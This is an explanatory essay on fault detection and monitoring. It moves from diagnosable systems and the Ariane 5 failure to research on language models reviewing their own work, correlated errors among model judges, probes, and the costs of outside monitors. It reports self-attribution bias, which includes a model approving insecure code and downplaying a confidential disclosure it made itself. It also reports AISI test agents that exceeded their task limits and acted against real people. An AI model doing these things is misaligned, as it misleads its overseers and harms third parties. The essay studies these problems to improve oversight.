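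The arrangement of the tests also matters. Suppose that A and B test each other and A also tests C. Each unit still has a tester, but if A and B fail each other and A passes C, either A or B could be the faulty unit. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that the two conditions are sufficient when no two units test each other, and worked out what is needed when some do.

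The number of tests needed rises quickly with the number of faulty units. A system needs at least five units and ten tests to identify two faulty units, and at least seven units and 21 tests to identify three. Engineers who can replace units one at a time need fewer tests. If five units are arranged in a ring and no more than two are faulty, five tests are always enough to find at least one faulty unit, which engineers can replace before testing again.

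Real systems break the assumptions. Healthy testers miss some faults, which is why diagnostic coverage is below 100%, and an intermittent fault may disappear between one test and the next. But the proof allows for the most misleading results that faulty units could produce, and real faults are often less misleading.

A tester known to be healthy removes the need for 2t + 1 units. A technician with a recently calibrated gauge can check any number of pressure sensors, even if most of them are wrong. This is a good reason to keep an outside monitor simple enough for people to test thoroughly on its own.

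The hardest assumption to justify is the limit on the number of faulty units, because one cause can affect all of them.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two units that measured its orientation and motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the other.

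The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation that had no purpose after lift-off. The software, reused from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later.

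Each unit followed its specification, which required it to report any software error, save a record and shut down its processor. That would have been reasonable for a random hardware fault, since the other unit would probably have kept working. Here the procedure shut down both units, although their hardware was healthy. The active unit also sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket began to break up about two seconds after the units stopped.

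So the units did detect an error, and the fault report helped destroy the rocket. Having the units test each other would not have prevented this, because each would have passed the other's tests until almost the moment both stopped. A third identical unit would have stopped too.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the problem. Nobody ran one, mainly because the units' specification did not include the new rocket's trajectory. Engineers had simulated the whole flight, but with software models in place of the real units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for tests with as much real equipment as possible, and for sensors to keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

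### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that a safety system has two channels, either of which can do the job, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one demand in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. Those failures alone occur in 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of demands, or 50 in a million. Engineers call the 5% the beta factor, β. If p is the chance that one channel fails,

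P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Shared-cause fraction | Both channels fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 12% | 121 |
| 20% | 201 |

If even 1% of failures have a shared cause, a double failure is about 11 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. A third channel would reduce the chance of all the channels failing independently to one in a billion. But in this simple model it would not change the 50-in-a-million chance of a shared failure, because the shared cause disables all three.

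The 5% figure is optimistic for some equipment. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggest fractions of 11% to 20%, depending on equipment type, where an earlier handbook had used 5% to 7%. The rates differed greatly between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment, so an average may be badly wrong for a particular plant.

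Hauge and colleagues group the causes of shared failures into design, environment, and operation and maintenance. Buying the second channel from another manufacturer may remove a shared design flaw, but it won't help if the same technician calibrates both channels with the same faulty gauge.

### Language models reviewing their own work

Many coding agents review their own changes before a person accepts them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to see whether such reviews depend on where the work appears in the conversation (*Self-Attribution Bias*, March 2026).

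In the test of correctness, a model wrote patches for real software bugs and rated each patch, and the projects' own test suites showed which patches worked. Discrimination between working and failing patches, measured by AUROC, depended on the position of the patch:

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's previous reply | 0.92 |
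| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

Out of 100 random pairs of a working and a failing patch, the model put about 1 in the wrong order when it reviewed them in a fresh conversation, and 8 to 11 when the patches were in its own replies. The extra errors came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches. These figures come from one coding test and are not averages over the ten models, but every model showed the bias in at least some settings.

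Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had in fact written the code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the format presented them as Claude's own work. A developer who tests a reviewer only on code it didn't write could therefore expect an AUROC of 0.99 but get 0.89 when it reviews its own.

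The effect on some individual ratings was much larger. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent sessions is unknown. But developers have little reason to wait for a better estimate, because putting the work in a new conversation before asking for a review is an easy remedy.

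### A fresh copy or a different model

A fresh copy of a model is not influenced by the earlier conversation, but it has the same weights as the copy that did the work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are planted errors. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

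This benefit is much smaller than the one Khullar and colleagues found. The tasks differ, since rating a patch is easier than finding every error in a document, and all the scores here are low. A fresh session is still worth using, but it does not help enough to make a poor reviewer good.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same material to compare fresh copies with other models as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written the material, and the other models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by a fresh copy. But a fresh copy and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh copies, because the two models found partly different errors.

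The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer rather than from using different models, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The smallest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also excluded one set of reviews whose records could not be verified. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

There is broader evidence that difference helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, puzzles and factual questions. One model proposed answers and another accepted or rejected them. They measured the benefit as

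gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, about 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. A checker that makes mistakes similar to the model's might accept 70% of the wrong answers, and then only about 66% of the accepted answers would be correct, a gain of 6 points.

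Lu and colleagues found that, across the models, checking by a model from another family helped most and self-checking helped least. Checking helped less the more alike the two models' answers were. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Checking was most useful for mathematical and logical tasks.

### Why nine models can be worth two

Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Shared training data is a plausible cause,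 but the study did not measure it.

A panel of models is therefore worth less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is approximately

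n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many similar models joined the panel, it could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors remained across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

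Voting can discard a correct answer that one model gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Probes and tests of the outcome

A probe reads the model's activations, so it does not rely on what the model writes about itself. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicted, before a model had written any code, whether the code would pass its tests. Its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length.

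But a probe can add little to what the model's output already reveals. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), probes for code correctness were barely better than a confidence score based on output probabilities when tested on one model, and slightly worse on another. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe was much better calibrated than the confidence models stated in words, but did not detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently. A misconception in the model's activations can mislead the probe too. A probe also needs access to those activations, which users of commercial models rarely have.

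A test of the outcome checks what the work does, so its result doesn't depend on what the model or controller computed about its own success. Developers can run a program on inputs with known results, and an operator can check a tank's level with a float switch. But the test covers only the cases in it, and it may share a source of error with the work. For example, a model that writes both a program and its tests can misread the request and get both wrong in the same way.

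| Monitor | What it examines | What it shares with the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | The finished work | All the weights | Tends to repeat the same mistakes |
| Different model | The finished work | Possibly training data | Shares many mistakes, and may be a weaker reviewer |
| Probe | The activations | The activations themselves | Misses consistent errors and needs inside access |
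| Test of the outcome | What the work does | Little, if someone else designs the test | Covers only the cases tested, and may come too late |

Testing the outcome is usually the best choice for work that can be run or measured before anyone depends on it. The other three are more useful when no such test exists, as with legal advice, or when the action itself could do harm.

### The case against outside monitors

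An outside monitor usually has less information than the system it checks. For example, a reviewer who sees only a finished program can't tell that the user asked for a different one. But less information doesn't always make a review worse. When Song withheld the original request from the reviewing models, the two weaker models scored 2 to 3 points higher and GPT-5.4 scored about the same, although these differences could be due to chance.

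A monitor can also report a fault too late. Engineers on Earth could not have saved Ariane 5 in the two seconds they had, and a controller on Mars would wait at least six minutes for a reply. Delay also matters for AI agents. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents it was testing had exceeded the limits of their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, added real-time monitoring and tightened limits on internet access.

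False alarms are another drawback. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others will raise 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. People who investigate 200 false alarms a day may start to approve flagged actions without looking. If every alarm stops the agent, the interruptions may do more damage than the monitor prevents.

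Two monitors in sequence can reduce this cost. Suppose a cheap probe examines every action, catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the rest, passing about 509 actions to the monitor described above. If the two make independent errors, they catch 8 or 9 of the 10 harmful actions with about 10 false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which a similar arrangement achieved most of the language model's performance at little more than the probe's cost. The independence assumption matters here too, since an unusual but harmless action might set off both monitors.

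All of this limits what a monitor can add, though it doesn't make self-reports more reliable. The limits may be getting tighter. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Choosing a check

Whether a monitor is worth its cost depends on how many faults it catches that the self-report misses. The expected saving per task is

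chance of a fault × share the self-report misses × share of those the monitor catches × cost of a miss.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's code changes are faulty, the agent's own review misses 40% of these, and a monitor catches half of the faults the review misses. If a missed fault costs $1,000, the monitor saves 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10 per change. If the monitor costs $1 per change to run and false alarms cost another $3 in engineers' time, it is worth having. If a missed fault costs only $100, the monitor saves $1 per change, which is less than the $4 it costs.

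The third factor is the easiest to overestimate. A monitor may catch 80% of all faults but only 20% of those the self-report misses, because the same faults are hard for both to detect. Developers therefore need to test the monitor on faults the self-report missed.

Before giving a monitor control, engineers also have to show that the state it triggers is safe. Deep Space 1's ordinary fault protection could shut down the Remote Agent, which was useful because the craft could run without it. Lunar Trailblazer's safe mode, however, turned the spacecraft's solar arrays away from the Sun.

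The table applies these considerations to common situations. The last column gives judgements, which developers or operators should adjust once they have their own measurements.

| Cost of a miss | Time available | Coverage shown by test | Independence of the monitor | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and easy to undo | Any | Unknown | Not needed | Use the self-report to decide what to check first |
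| Moderate | Hours or days | High for the expected faults | Same design or model | Use the self-report, with periodic checks of the outcome |
| Moderate | Hours or days | Low or unknown | Different model or design | Add the monitor, and test the outcome where possible |
| High | Hours or days | Any | Separate sensors, or an outcome test that someone else designed | Wait for the outside check before acting |
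| High | Seconds | High under realistic conditions | Separate sensors, power supply and design | Let the monitor act automatically, using a response that engineers have tested |
| High | Seconds | Low or unknown | Shared design, data or model | Keep the system out of this situation, or allow only actions that people can undo |
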